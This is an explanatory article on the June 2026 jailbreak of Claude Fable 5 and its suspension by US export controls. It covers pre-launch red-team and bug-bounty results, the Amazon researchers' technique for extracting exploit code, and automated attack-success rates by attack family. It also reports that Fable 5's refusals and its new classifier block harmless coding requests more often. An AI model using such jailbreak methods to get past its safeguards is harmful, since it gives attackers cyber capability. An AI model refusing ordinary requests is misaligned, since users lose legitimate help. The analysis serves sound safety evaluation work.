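- how easily someone can find it

The first score limits the overall rating, so a jailbreak that offers nothing new gets a low rating even if it is easy to find. As with uplift, the same jailbreak will score lower once other tools offer the same capabilities. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then. The rating could help a developer decide which jailbreak to repair first. To estimate expected harm, the developer would also need to know how many people are likely to use the jailbreak and how long it will keep working.

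## The jailbreak and suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced it out of use, because researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that got past its cybersecurity safeguards. The controls lasted 18 days. Developers and governments had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model, and Anthropic and the White House disagreed about this one.

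### The safeguards at launch

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic called the strongest model in the world for cybersecurity. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for people who defend critical software. The public got Fable 5, with classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

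A user whom the classifiers caught therefore got only what Opus 4.8 would have given them anyway. Someone who removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would have Mythos 5's abilities. In a test of turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits, Anthropic measured a success rate of 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days so its staff could look for attacks spread over many requests. It wanted any remaining jailbreak to be slow and costly enough for the company to notice before anyone used it at scale, but did not claim that the safeguards were unbreakable. It expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The table gives the main results of the red teaming before launch.

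| Testers and target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty, Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty, Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs, Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | A Firefox exploit, no universal jailbreak |
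| Anthropic's automated attacker, Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of short tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| AISI, Fable 5 | A few hours | Answers to single questions about cyberattacks |
| AISI, Fable 5 | About two more days | Some malicious actions in sequence, but no reliable completion of long tasks |

Although the private bounty looks like the cleanest result, its 2,000 failures are still compatible, by the rule of three, with a success rate of 0.15% per submission. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 independent submissions would have a 78% chance of at least one success. Bounty participants also could not automate attacks through Anthropic's API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

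AISI warned that its times came from a compressed test and did not measure how robust Fable 5 was compared with other models. Even so, Anthropic knew at launch that skilled testers could get answers to individual forbidden questions within hours. It also acknowledged in its launch post that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

### The Amazon report and the export controls

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls in this way.

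Anthropic responded that evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter had given no details of the threat, and officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order. The company said the technique had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

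Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) gives a fuller account. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

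These comparisons are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker little help, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. If Amazon's researchers had tried it only on easy vulnerabilities, weaker models would match the results even if the technique could extract much more from Fable 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities particular to Mythos 5, but it published no test of the technique on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do.

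The government's public account was shorter and harsher. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. In the post, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, he said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or remove the model, and "Dario refused". A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. It is still disputed whether officials first gave Anthropic a real chance to repair the safeguard.

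The reach of the jailbreak is also unclear. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, relayed reports that the jailbreak had given access to Mythos 5 and had made the White House worry about access from China. Since the two models share their weights, an official could describe any bypass of Fable 5's safeguards as access to Mythos 5. That description would be accurate for a universal jailbreak, but misleading for one that only got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work.

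### What changed before the return

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

The main technical change was a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

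When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic did not limit it by nationality or restrict it to vetted users. Mythos 5 remained restricted, as it had been at launch. Anthropic was already retaining traffic for 30 days. It added a HackerOne programme for outsiders to report cybersecurity jailbreaks, and said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night.

The other terms concerned future conduct. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed them in a letter that Reuters quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic itself promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

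There is little published evidence that these changes were enough. The figure of over 99% applies to one known technique, and Anthropic did not say how many attempts it was based on or whether the testers could revise the technique after a block. If the remaining 1% were complete successes and attempts were independent, an attacker would need 69 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success. That might be enough for Anthropic to notice, since nearly all of them would trigger the classifier. But the next attacker would look for a different technique, and the figure doesn't bound the risk from that.

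CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic published no numbers from the tests. That judgment is awkward for the government, because the old safeguards were in place when the Commerce Department issued its order. In a post on X quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He did not say what level of resistance they had required.

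### An automated test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

Independent researchers ran a much broader test of the two models, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and four families of automated attack. Two are adaptive, one makes a single persuasive attempt, and the last uses fixed disguises. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models found the response harmful. The rate for repeated revision against Opus 4.8 is calculated from the published counts.

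| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search (adaptive) | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| Repeated revision (adaptive, incomplete runs) | about 7.7% | 4.7% |
| Single persuasive attempt | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.2% or less | 0.2% or less |

The adaptive families produced 570 of the 620 confirmed harmful responses from Fable 5 (92%) and 76% of the 1,315 from Opus 4.8. A static test with the fixed disguises would have made both models look almost perfectly safe. Most successful adaptive attacks took only one or two steps and involved no human expert, so the low success rates don't mean that each success took much effort.

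Grading affected the numbers as much as the choice of model did. For tree search and persuasion combined, Fable 5's attack success rate was 2.72%. It would have been 4.45% if one judge's vote had been enough, and 0.82% if all five judges had to agree. An earlier version of the test used three judges, one of which confirmed at least 99% of the attempts it graded and in effect decided the result. People checked only small samples.

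The results first appeared in June 2026. The public could use Fable 5 that month only from 9 to 12 June, so the attacks on it probably took place before the suspension and did not test the new classifier. The researchers also did not try to reproduce a full commercial system with output filters and monitoring. Some blocking may still have been active, since Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the attempts in those two families, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8.

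When the researchers counted only attempts that got a response, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. They concluded that Fable 5's advantage against this attack came largely from answering less often. That is still a real advantage against misuse, because an attacker who gets no response has failed, but users lose harmless answers if a model declines too readily.

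On cybersecurity requests, tree search and persuasion together succeeded 0.28% of the time against Fable 5 and 9.24% against Opus 4.8. Neither method got Fable 5 to fulfil any request to develop exploits, but Amazon's researchers obtained exploit code from it at about the same time. The test used openly harmful requests, while Amazon's technique drew on work that resembles ordinary defence. The low average over thousands of requests therefore did not rule out a weakness to a kind of request that the test did not cover.

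Later results give no reason to expect steady progress. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, had an attack success rate of 8.19% on the same two families, three times that of Fable 5. The researchers used a newer attacking model against it, which may explain part of the difference. Resistance to persuasion declined the most, while resistance to tree search on child-safety requests improved.

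### Whether one jailbreak justifies withdrawal

On one reading, Amazon's report alone showed that the risk was unacceptable. Anthropic had relied on the model's safeguards in deciding to release it, and testers had spent thousands of hours on them, yet the report reached the government within three days of the launch. Attackers might hold other jailbreaks that nobody had reported. Suspending access was reversible, unlike a serious cyberattack. Sacks added that a company known for its concern with safety should not have dismissed the jailbreak as minor.

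Anthropic argued that every model has some jailbreak, so withdrawing models after any narrow one would stop nearly all new releases. On this view, regulators should ask how hard a jailbreak is to find, how many kinds of harmful task it unlocks, and what it adds to existing tools. Red teaming supports the premise, since AISI had jailbroken every system it had tested. A narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 therefore almost certainly existed before Amazon looked for one, and finding it should not have changed anyone's estimate of the risk much.

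A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model's safeguards are dangerously weak. Suppose also that researchers would find a narrow jailbreak within a week in 99% of weak systems and 95% of adequate ones. Finding one then raises the official's estimate only to about 21%. If researchers would find a universal jailbreak within a week in half of weak systems and 5% of adequate ones, finding one raises the estimate from 20% to 71%.

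The argument for withdrawal therefore depends on the jailbreak being worse than the usual narrow kind. The government may have had unpublished evidence that it was. The public evidence better supports Anthropic's reading, but much of that evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a strong commercial interest in the result. If its comparison with other models is right, the suspension also did little to prevent the harm in Amazon's report, because anyone could still get the same exploit demonstration from those models. Meanwhile, the defenders in Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

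Better evidence could have narrowed the dispute within days. The most useful test would have been to try Amazon's technique on tasks that separate Mythos 5 from weaker models, such as the Firefox test. A success rate near Opus 4.8's 8.8% would have shown that the technique unlocked little, while one near 88.4% would have justified the government's alarm. Trying the technique on the full range of forbidden cybersecurity tasks would have shown how broadly it worked.

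The effort required is harder to judge, because Anthropic did not publish how long Amazon's researchers worked or how many attempts they made. Its description suggests that the technique was simple. If so, a less skilled attacker could probably have used it, and Anthropic's claim that universal jailbreaks would be very expensive to produce doesn't address that concern. Anthropic could have searched the traffic it kept from 9 to 12 June for other people using the technique, which would have shown whether the monitoring it relied on could detect a jailbreak already in use. Neither of its statements reports such a search.

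When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a severity scale with the four criteria that the Frontier Model Forum later put in its draft. The draft caps a jailbreak's rating according to how much ability the jailbreak adds, so Amazon's technique would rate low if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work. That rating would depend mostly on a comparison that only Anthropic had published, so an outside body such as CAISI would need to repeat the comparison before a government could rely on the result.
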